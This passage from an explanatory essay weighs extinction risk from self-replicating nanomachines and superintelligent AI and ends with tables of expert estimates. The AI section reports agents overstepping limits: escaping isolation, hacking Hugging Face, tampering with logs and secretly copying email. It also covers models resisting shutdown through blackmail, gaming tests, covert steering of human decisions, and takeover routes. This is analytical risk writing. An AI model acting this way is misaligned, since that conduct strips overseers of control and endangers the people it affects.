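Self-replicating machines would also need a great deal of energy. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would take about 100 megajoules, and burning a kilogram of wood releases only 19, so the machines would have to burn about five kilograms of wood for every kilogram of copies. He concluded that they might be unable to convert all the world's biomass using chemical energy alone. This limit wouldn't protect living things, because the machines would also kill the organisms they burned for fuel.

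Some chemical elements would be scarce. The designs that Freitas examined were 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, compared with about 0.2% for the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. If that delay applied throughout the example above, the 28 hours would become about seven weeks. But Freitas gave the figure for the primitive designs of the time, and a better design might need less sulphur.

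Waste heat is a tighter limit. The last doubling would burn half the world's biomass, as much as all the earlier ones combined. If it took 1,000 seconds, the machines would heat the Earth's surface nearly 300 times as fast as sunlight does and ignite the biomass they were consuming. Freitas calculated that they would have to spread their consumption of the biomass over about 20 months to keep the warming to 4°C, which he thought was near the level climate scientists would notice immediately. Machines that worked faster would run hotter and be easier for satellites to detect.

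The 20-month figure is probably too high. Freitas's calculation uses 100 megajoules per kilogram of biomass, about five times the energy that burning it would release. If the total heat is limited to what the biomass contains, the machines could finish in about four months with the same 4°C of warming, which would still leave time to respond.

A more serious difficulty is that people would be dead long before the machines had consumed everything. In one of Freitas's examples, heat starts to slow the machines only when their total mass reaches about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of the world's biomass. Humanity weighs several times that. Machines that attacked only people or staple crops could therefore do enormous harm before heat slowed them.

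Freitas also considered machines that would grow on something other than living things.

| Scenario | What the machines would consume | Speed | How people might detect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray plankton | Methane and carbon dioxide in the sea | Not estimated | Warming near the sea floor, before they had used a billionth of the carbon |
| Gray dust | Air and sunlight | Two days to block out the sun | Air sampling, or a 1% dimming of sunlight |
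| Gray lichen | Rock and sunlight | 2.6 years to match the weight of all life | Regular sampling of soil and rock |

Gray dust is the most alarming of these. Sunlight would go from 1% dimmer to completely dark in only three and a half hours, so defenders would have to find the dust in air samples much earlier. Particles of the size Freitas considered would take about 16 years to fall ten kilometres through still air. Rain would presumably bring many of them down sooner, but the dust could still outlast a refuge's ten-year food supply. Freitas thought it would be very difficult, though possible in theory, to build such machines almost entirely from the few elements common in air.

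As a defence, Freitas proposed a fleet of machines, launched from a million sites, that would drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. Defenders would have to build the fleet before the attack, with technology as advanced as the attacker's. His general conclusion that defenders could detect every scenario early enough to stop it depends on the same condition. He recommended infrared monitoring by satellite, a research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and reproduce in the wild.

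Joy wanted to go further and give up the technology. Freitas and Merkle replied that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly delay responsible groups that might otherwise develop defences.

### Accidents and weapons

Freitas thought a runaway replicator was highly unlikely to arise purely by accident. The fastest-growing bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, but they haven't consumed the world because each kind can digest only certain foods and needs the right temperature and acidity. A machine able to eat every kind of living thing would have to do much more than any bacterium can, so somebody would have to work on it deliberately for a long time. Freitas saw more danger in the near term from simple machines that ate a single uniform material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. These could wreck the world's transport, but people could survive the loss.

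Useful manufacturing does not require free-living machines. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, described a large factory made up of many tiny fabricators and calculated that it should be able to duplicate itself. Such factories could multiply exponentially, as assemblers would, but only while somebody supplied them with power, raw materials and instructions, so they could not replicate in the wild.

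Chris Phoenix and Drexler developed the point in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised its argument that non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. An engineer would therefore have no commercial reason to build anything resembling gray goo. Drexler said the same year that he wished he had never used the term.

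None of this would stop someone who wanted a runaway replicator as a weapon. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave median estimates of 5% for extinction from nanotechnology weapons by 2100 and 0.5% for extinction from a nanotechnology accident.

According to Freitas, an attacker would do best to let the machines multiply quietly and attack only once there were enough of them. Defenders would have the advantage while the machines were still multiplying, because they could have their own machines in place beforehand and because a complicated machine is easier to break than to build. They would lose most of that advantage once the attack began. Freitas estimated that about 10²¹ monitoring machines could inspect every cell of every plant, animal and fungus about once a year. Together they would occupy only 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large power stations.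 But they would have to pass through the body of every living thing, including every person, and it is hard to imagine the world agreeing to that before an attack.

### Whether an arms race could end in extinction

Drexler complained that talk of gray goo had diverted attention from strategic competition between states. A factory that can make another factory can also produce weapons very quickly, so weapons can destabilize that competition without copying themselves.

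Suppose a factory can build a copy of itself in a day. A country that starts a week before its rival would have 128 times as many factories for as long as both keep doubling. After a month, one factory would become about a billion. Real factories would run short of power, land and raw materials long before then, but a small head start might still decide a war.

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could strike back after an attack. It helps that missiles and submarines take years to build, and that satellites and inspectors can count many of them. With molecular manufacturing, a country might make enough cheap sensors to find its rival's submarines. A factory could switch from bicycles to weapons in a day, so inspectors could not be sure for long that a country was unarmed. A government that expected to fall permanently behind would have a reason to attack while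 it still could, and its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to attack even sooner.

This is a good argument that the technology could cause a terrible war, but a much weaker argument that it could cause extinction. As with a plague, a government would have no motive to kill its own citizens and little reason to hunt down islanders and farmers in neutral countries. Most weapons also stop killing when people stop using them. Such a war could kill billions and still leave hundreds of millions alive.

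The outcome might still be almost as bad as extinction. A country that won outright could use the same factories to police everyone else indefinitely, which could amount to an existential catastrophe. This may be partly why Bostrom put the misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his 2002 list.

A war would probably kill everyone only if somebody built weapons that kept killing after the war had lost its purpose. Self-replicating machines could do this, and unlike a plague or a nuclear arsenal, they could also search for survivors. A state might build them as a deterrent, threatening that its own destruction would mean everyone's. A group that wanted human extinction, as Aum Shinrikyo did, might also try to build them, and would have a better chance if the factories became as common as computers. An arms race would make it more likely that somebody built such weapons and harder for countries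 to cooperate on a defence.

### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

All of this depends on whether an assembler could work. The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist at Rice University, who set out his objections in Scientific American in 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to hold all the atoms taking part in a chemical reaction to control it. Because its fingers would also be made of atoms, there would not be room for enough of them around the reaction. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His other objection, "sticky fingers", was that atoms would bond to the manipulator and not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him in its account of the dispute as writing that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

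Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, published by the Foresight Institute, that he had never proposed fingers that handled individual atoms. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position to react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes already do precise chemistry without such fingers, as do ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented the two men's last exchange, in Chemical & Engineering News. The Foresight Institute says that Smalley now accepted that an assembler could use something like enzymes or ribosomes as tools. The concession was limited, because he objected that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water makes the materials of living things, not steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his factories would work without a solvent. They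 did not settle the central question of whether mechanical positioning without a solvent could produce a wide enough range of reactions.

Some observers thought Drexler had the stronger case. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology since he set it out rigorously in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, judged that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong.

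But a machine can obey the laws of physics and still be too difficult to build. Heat, for example, makes small parts jitter. Freitas cites a calculation by Drexler that a force sensor ten nanometres across would misread a small force 0.2% of the time at room temperature and 16% of the time at about 700°C. An assembler that had to place a billion atoms would need either much more reliable parts or very good error correction. Supporters have not shown how to achieve this, though critics have not proved it impossible.

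### What exists in 2026

Researchers can now do several of the things an assembler would have to do, but in separate laboratories and with quite different materials.

DNA is good for building small structures because its strands stick together in predictable ways. In 2018, researchers in Munich reported building a tiny robotic arm from DNA and moving it with electric fields. A group at New York University has made DNA structures that serve as templates for copies of themselves. The experimenters must supply ready-made pieces and repeatedly change the temperature and lighting, so these structures could not reproduce in the wild.

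Biochemists can also design proteins that have never existed in nature. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Designed proteins can bind to chosen targets and speed up some reactions. But they are flexible molecules that mostly work in water, unlike the stiff, diamond-like parts in Drexler's plans.

The closest existing technique to building things atom by atom uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose extremely sharp tip can move single atoms on a surface. Researchers at IBM used one in 1989 to spell out the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. Physicists have since used related methods to place phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum computers. The equipment is vastly larger than what it makes, and it is slow. Even at one atom per second, a billion-atom assembler would take about 32 years to build, assuming the tip could make the right bonds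 in three dimensions.

Self-replicating nanotechnology would need a machine that can build a wide range of stiff structures to order, including its own parts, and no one has built one yet. Living cells already copy themselves from simple chemicals, and biologists can reprogram them, which is one reason mirror bacteria now look like a nearer danger than self-replicating machines.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi has followed the field since he read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in about 1990. In *Nanotechnology* (1995), a page of notes he revised in July 2026, he first predicted that molecular machines would transform the world, but wrote in 2004 that he no longer believed this. He now writes that molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but not in the way Drexler proposed. Even researchers whom Drexler inspired have turned to wetter, messier and more chemical approaches, and Shalizi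 doesn't attribute this to stupidity or closed minds. He still expects powerful molecular technologies, but thinks they will probably resemble biology more than clockwork.

### Why the concern faded

Researchers found good reasons to worry less about accidents. Freitas's limits also rule out the scenario in which self-replicating machines destroy the living world in a day or two.

Policymakers had meanwhile found a more immediate problem in nanoparticles, which were already in products that could be tested and regulated. Britain's Royal Society concluded in 2004 that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* described an emerging consensus that researchers should investigate the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. The word "nanotechnology" came to mean materials science, and most discussions of its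 safety no longer covered assemblers.

Nobody has refuted the argument about weapons in the same way. Freitas showed that people might be able to defend themselves against replicators if they prepared well in advance, but not that they would. The argument lost its urgency mainly because nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book.

The risk of extinction from nanotechnology in a given period is the chance that someone develops the technology in that time, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. No one has built an assembler in four decades, which is a good reason to lower estimates of the chance of development, at least for the near future, but is almost no evidence about whether the technology would kill everyone once developed. A breakthrough, perhaps by an advanced AI system, could quickly make development more likely again, and governments would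 have few of the defences that Freitas recommended in 2000.

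## Machine superintelligence: how loss of control could lead to extinction

A superintelligence would be software, and could do harm only through the equipment it controlled and the people it persuaded. Because it has no particular way of killing, the danger is harder to picture than a plague or a swarm of self-replicating machines, but it also lacks some of their limits. A superintelligence that set out to kill everyone could use any available means, including engineered organisms and molecular machines, and could combine several. It could prepare for years before anyone knew there was a conflict. If people developed a vaccine or closed a border, it could try something else, and it could search for survivors.

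All this matters only if somebody builds such a system and it acts against people.

### The argument in five premises

The usual argument that this could happen runs as follows:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. It has reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off.
4. It can overcome human resistance.
5. Everyone dies as a result.

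Here, a system has a goal if its actions reliably tend towards some result and it finds another way when the first one fails. It need not be conscious or feel anything about people.

As with the steps towards an engineered plague, the chances of the premises multiply. Someone who gives each premise 90% gets 59% for the conclusion, while someone who gives each 50% gets 3%, so moderate disagreement about each premise can lead to enormous disagreement about the conclusion. But the premises are connected. A system far more capable than any human would also be harder to resist, so anyone who treats the premises as independent will probably get too low a figure.

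The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, accepts the whole argument. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if it comes this decade. MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

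According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel in September 2026 defined loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Extinction could also result from deliberate misuse. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that experts also worry about people using extremely powerful AI as a weapon. If a group like Aum Shinrikyo did this, the argument would not need its second premise, because the system would have exactly the goals the group intended.

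### Whether anybody will build one

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody has found a reason why its abilities should be the highest possible. Superintelligence is therefore probably possible, but we can't infer from this when it might arrive.

AI progress is often measured by the length of the tasks a system can complete about half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the best systems could manage only seconds-long tasks in 2023 and now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite estimates that capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, systems would progress from a day's work to a three-month project in six doublings,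 or two years. The trend may not last, and test tasks usually have clearer instructions and scoring than ordinary work.

AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase by November 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. It also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, with people providing only high-level supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and because much code is routine, Claude's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the progress. But Pistillo and colleagues also cite a November assessment by METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast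 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems were probably contributing.

If AI systems took over AI research completely, progress might speed up sharply, because better systems would amount to a larger research workforce, which would produce still better systems. Chan and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, call this an intelligence explosion. They concentrate on software because a better system can be used for research immediately, while new chips take years to manufacture.

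New ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress. Economists describe the balance between these effects with a number, *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency doubles the amount they do. If *r* is 1, each doubling in efficiency takes as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each takes about a fifth less time than the one before. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about a fifth longer.

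Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Several bottlenecks might slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if each experiment has to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Training runs could also slow progress, since each can take three months or more. So could tasks that AI systems cannot do. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times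 faster. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin, and AI companies hold much of the data that would settle the question.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. In their view, a system trained mainly to predict text lacks a reliable model of the world and so makes mistakes that no competent person would. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from July 2025, added that rapid improvement had stopped, citing the modest gains of GPT-4.5. Results from 2026 have made that claim out of date, but the criticism about reliability has held up better. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6,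 OpenAI's newest major model, fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that models that do well on benchmarks often don't make people more productive.

But the first premise doesn't depend on language models. LeCun is working on an alternative that he expects to be more capable, so he disputes the method and the timetable but not the possibility.

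LeCun also thinks people are worrying about the wrong thing. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a November broadcast by a public affairs network in Washington State, quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will mediate all the information people receive. Other sceptics say that talk of doom distracts from present harms and could lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones. These are good reasons to be careful about the remedy, but they do not show that the risk is small. Chan and colleagues list both the erosion of checks on power and loss of control as dangers.

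### Whether its goals would be the intended ones

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its behaviour scores well. They do not write a goal into it, and more than one goal can produce the same good behaviour. A system rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests might learn to write correct code, or it might learn to get the tests to pass by any means available. Nobody could tell which it had learned until it had a chance to tamper with the tests.

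On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI wasn't sure of the cause, but thought it might be safety training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

The companies say openly that they have not solved the problem. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Testing is less reliable because recent models can often recognise a test and change their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues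 describe a model that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. Standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from ordinary models.

One objection is that some kinds of AI would be safe however capable they became. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause extinction, because a good imitator does roughly what a person would do, and very few people would try to kill everyone. They also reject the idea that part of the imitator would develop its own aims and take over the rest. The argument seems reasonable for pure imitators. Today's leading systems began that way but are no longer pure imitators, because developers now also have them attempt mathematics and coding problems and reward the attempts that succeed. This training can teach them methods that no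 person would use.

Another hope is that AI systems will help to align their successors. According to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, *If Anyone Builds It* treats this as circular, since somebody would first have to align the helper. That objection seems too quick, because a weaker system that people can check might still do useful work on a stronger one, just as people do. But Pistillo and colleagues warn of a cycle in which a misaligned system influences the training of the next one, or sabotages its safety tests, so that each generation is more capable and no better aligned.

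The best reason to doubt this premise is probably that wrong goals are not always dangerous. Most people's goals differ from their employers', and little harm comes of it. Current AI systems mostly do what people ask, and a successor with slightly wrong goals might just be annoying. MIRI answers that small differences matter more as a system gains the power to pursue its goals without help or permission. Colleagues, laws and the need for wages restrain an employee with odd priorities, but a superintelligence might face none of these restraints.

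### Why it might seek power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and later Nick Bostrom, argued that systems with very different goals would have some of the same reasons to act. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any project. A system cannot finish its work if people switch it off, and it will work on something else if they change its goals. So a machine designed to prove theorems and one designed to sell shoes would both have a reason to acquire resources and resist interference, even without an instinct for survival.

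LeCun has argued that the human desire to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, and that people are wrong to connect it with intelligence. He is right that the desire doesn't come automatically with intelligence. But the argument from useful means requires only that a system have a goal and be able to see what would help achieve it.

A better objection is that power is useful mainly for large, open-ended goals. A system that only has to answer one question by five o'clock gains almost nothing by taking over a data centre. It might also gain nothing from a failed attempt. A commenter in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* suggests that AIs unaware that they could escape or take over would probably not try. But AI companies want agents that can pursue broad goals for weeks with little supervision, because those are the most valuable. A system that behaves well because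 it expects a takeover attempt to fail will also have less reason to behave well as it becomes stronger.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the others. They found a way to exchange messages, accessed the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI said this was an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

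This is good evidence for a weak form of the premise. Nobody had told the agents to gain access to other companies' computers, but more access helped with the task, so they took it. Their behavior is not evidence that they had lasting plans or cared about their own survival. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further and says observation shows that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct". Some models have threatened to blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down, but researchers had set up those situations to see whether the models would do so.

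Other cases have followed. California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The state alleges at least 80 instances of agents acting outside their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, a Czech news report. OpenAI rejects the claims as presented. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes agents from Meta and xAI that read or tried to reach private data without permission. Meta called its cases isolated and blamed several on the model making things up. Some suspicious events have had ordinary causes. Investigators traced November's computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic control to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. An American cabinet secretary had repeated a contact's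 suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible.

Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI systems, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could disprove. This is partly fair. If a dangerous system would behave well until it could win, its good behaviour proves little and can't disprove their argument. Yet the argument does make some predictions about weaker systems, for example that they will sometimes cheat, conceal it and take more access than they were permitted, and systems now do all three. However, a less frightening theory, that training rewards passing tests too strongly, predicts the same behaviour, and that problem might be easier to fix.

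### Whether people could stop it

A superintelligence would have advantages that no human adversary has had. It could copy itself, work without rest and share what each copy learned. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company could use its computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

People would start with almost every advantage except intelligence, though, including control of the power stations, factories and armies. The best chess program will beat any human from an equal position but can lose if it starts with too few pieces. Chan and colleagues also accept that even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and new materials need supply chains. Defenders would have their own AI systems as well. A review of Yudkowsky and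 Soares's book in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, treats as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

The usual reply is that people may hand the pieces over. Russell describes a slow loss of control in which offices, companies and governments delegate more and more work to machines, and people lose the skills to take it back. Each step saves money, and the machines don't have to defeat anyone. Pistillo and colleagues describe the same process inside AI companies, where people still set the main research directions and make the most consequential decisions, but AI systems do most of the execution. Keeping the final decision may not help much. In one trial they cite, people choosing between research options picked, 86% of the time, the one their AI agent had secret instructions to favour.

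The July incident offers some evidence on how well people respond. The attack lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until the 19th. People regained control, and OpenAI said no customer data was affected. But the response came after the attack had ended, and the agents do not seem to have planned to persist.

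Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected AI progress to be gradual, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Both men know the systems well, but these are judgements rather than demonstrations. Amodei's scenario would be an economic disaster, but most of the world's farmers could still harvest their crops.

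### RAND's three routes to extinction

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND examined the gap between a disaster and human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, and set aside whether it would try. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would refute it.

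| Route | What an AI would have to do | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Start a war through a role in launch decisions, by deceiving officials, or by taking control of weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Create and spread a pandemic, then reach the communities that had isolated themselves | Not clear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out |
| Geoengineering | Organise secret mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though the AI's part in it is unclear |

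The team took seriously the possibility that an AI could start a nuclear war, for example by feeding false sensor data to the people who decide on a launch. Its finding depends more on the limits of the weapons than on those of the AI. Even if an AI fired every warhead, the war would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and could not irradiate all the world's farmland.

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that pathogens could probably achieve nearly 100% lethality and spread rapidly around the world. But killing communities that had isolated themselves would require human helpers or capable robots, and by then most of the people who kept the AI's power stations and data centres running would be dead. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team thought the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly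 shut down.

Surprisingly, geoengineering could also cause extinction. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live. Carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. Warming from the industrial gases would reach everyone and outlast the food in any refuge, so it passes two tests that nuclear war fails.

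Hiding production on this scale would be very difficult. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed that emissions of a banned refrigerant had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, less than a ten-thousandth of Vermeer's figure, and realized that somebody was making it. In RAND's scenario the AI stockpiles the gases before releasing them, which would make them harder to detect in the air but leave an enormous store for someone to find. The climate would also take years to heat up, and people would spend those years trying to stop it.

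RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of the routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

An AI that lacked any one of these four would fail. The team thought somebody might plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. They noted that an attacker could combine methods, so a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

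Vermeer fairly summed this up by writing that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though not impossible. The study's team had set out to show that there was no scenario in which AI could cause extinction, but found one that it called a true extinction threat and another that it could not dismiss.

Vermeer did not think this justified halting AI development, because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He preferred measures that would also reduce other dangers: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and research on AI safety. A reader who thinks the catastrophe is more probable than Vermeer does could agree with his reasoning and still want a halt.

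### What RAND left out

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risks, replied the following month in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods people already know. We cannot reliably predict what a far more intelligent system would do by listing what we would do ourselves.

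A superintelligence could use methods we don't know about, which makes RAND's obstacles less certain, but we can't tell how much less. One reader answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that a critic ought to name at least one strategy RAND had missed. Russell offers examples such as machines that block out the sun for a few days or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Nobody knows how to do either, and both would require industry on a scale that would be hard to overlook.

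The Observatory's other, more damaging criticism is that RAND imagined an AI trying to kill billions of people who still ran the world, whereas conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked and have people build whatever it needed under some false pretext.

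This deals with several of the obstacles RAND identified. An AI in control would not have to hide a chemical plant or rush to finish before the electricity failed. It could wait until robots could maintain its data centres, and it could locate every remote settlement before doing anything that might alarm the people there.

The comparison with Rotterdam is imperfect, however, because the Dutch surrendered expecting most people to live. A population that expected to die would have much less reason to give up. An AI would therefore have to hide its intentions as well as win, or gain control so gradually that there was never a moment to resist. It would also still need people to mine, build and repair things for some time, perhaps a long time, and they would have some leverage during it if they understood what was happening.

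### Why it might kill everyone, or might not

RAND's list begins with an AI whose objective is human extinction. Many who worry about superintelligence think an AI is unlikely to have that objective and would not need it to cause extinction. They see two other reasons why people might die.

One reason a superintelligent system might kill everyone is that people could interfere with it. As long as humans could switch it off or build a rival with different goals, it would be safer without them. This reason is strongest during a struggle for control and weakens afterwards. A few thousand hunters in the Arctic, for example, could not build a rival superintelligence, so a system concerned only with its safety might not pursue them. It might also find it easier to disarm people than to kill them.

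The other reason is that people and machines need some of the same things. Humans have driven many animals to extinction without wishing them harm, by turning their habitats into farmland. A superintelligence that kept expanding its factories and power plants might cover the land where food grows, or heat the planet beyond what people can stand, since machines can tolerate a much wider range of temperatures than crops. Because the whole environment would change, there would be no remote refuges, and the superintelligence would not have to search for survivors. RAND did not examine this possibility, since it assumed in all three of its routes that the AI wanted people dead.

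Such a system would give up very little by sparing humanity. Civilisation uses about 20 terawatts of power, roughly one part in 9,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A system that cared even slightly about people might leave them that much, and one trained on centuries of human writing could well come to care. It might also keep people because they were useful, or because it was uncertain about its own goals and did not want to destroy something it could not replace. But a system whose goals gave it no reason to spare people would take even this small amount of power for itself.

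The fifth premise is therefore less secure than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book implies, even if the first four are true. A superintelligence might take permanent control and still leave many people alive.

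## How experts and forecasters have ranked the three risks

The published rankings of the three risks are not all based on the same outcome, and the order depends on which outcome people estimate. A forecaster who thinks a technology could kill a tenth of humanity may still think it very unlikely to kill everyone.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median estimates from a survey at that year's Oxford conference. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated twelve risks for the Global Challenges Foundation. The philosopher Toby Ord published estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), and James Fodor replied the same year with much lower ones. Aird (2020) collected these and many others in a database. The newest figures come from the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar reported the results on AI and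 Williams reported those on biology, each writing with the institute.

| Estimate | Respondents | Outcome and horizon | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | The two authors, after workshops | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0% to 10% | 0.01% or 0.0001% | 0.01% |
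| Ord, 2020 | The author | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | Part of a 2% category |
| Fodor, 2020 | The author | Existential catastrophe (AI) or extinction (pathogens) within 100 years | 0.05% | 0.0002% | No estimate |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 88 on AI, 77 on pathogens | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | Not asked |
| XPT specialists, 2022 | 29 AI experts, 7 biology experts | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% | 1.01%, including natural pathogens | Not asked |

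AI has the highest or joint highest figure in every row except 2015, where the range is too wide to rank. The 2015 row has two figures for pathogens because Williams gives 0.01% and Aird gives 0.0001%.

The estimates in the table agree much more on the order of the risks than on their size. Fodor's figure for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's, and his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 10,000 times lower. Some of the difference comes from definitions. Ord estimated existential risk, so his figure for AI includes futures in which a machine rules over survivors. Fodor considered only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and left out deliberate misuse. He also warned readers not to take his numbers very seriously, because he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

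### How the order changed with the death toll in 2008

The Oxford survey asked about three levels of severity, which makes it unusually informative.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
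| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

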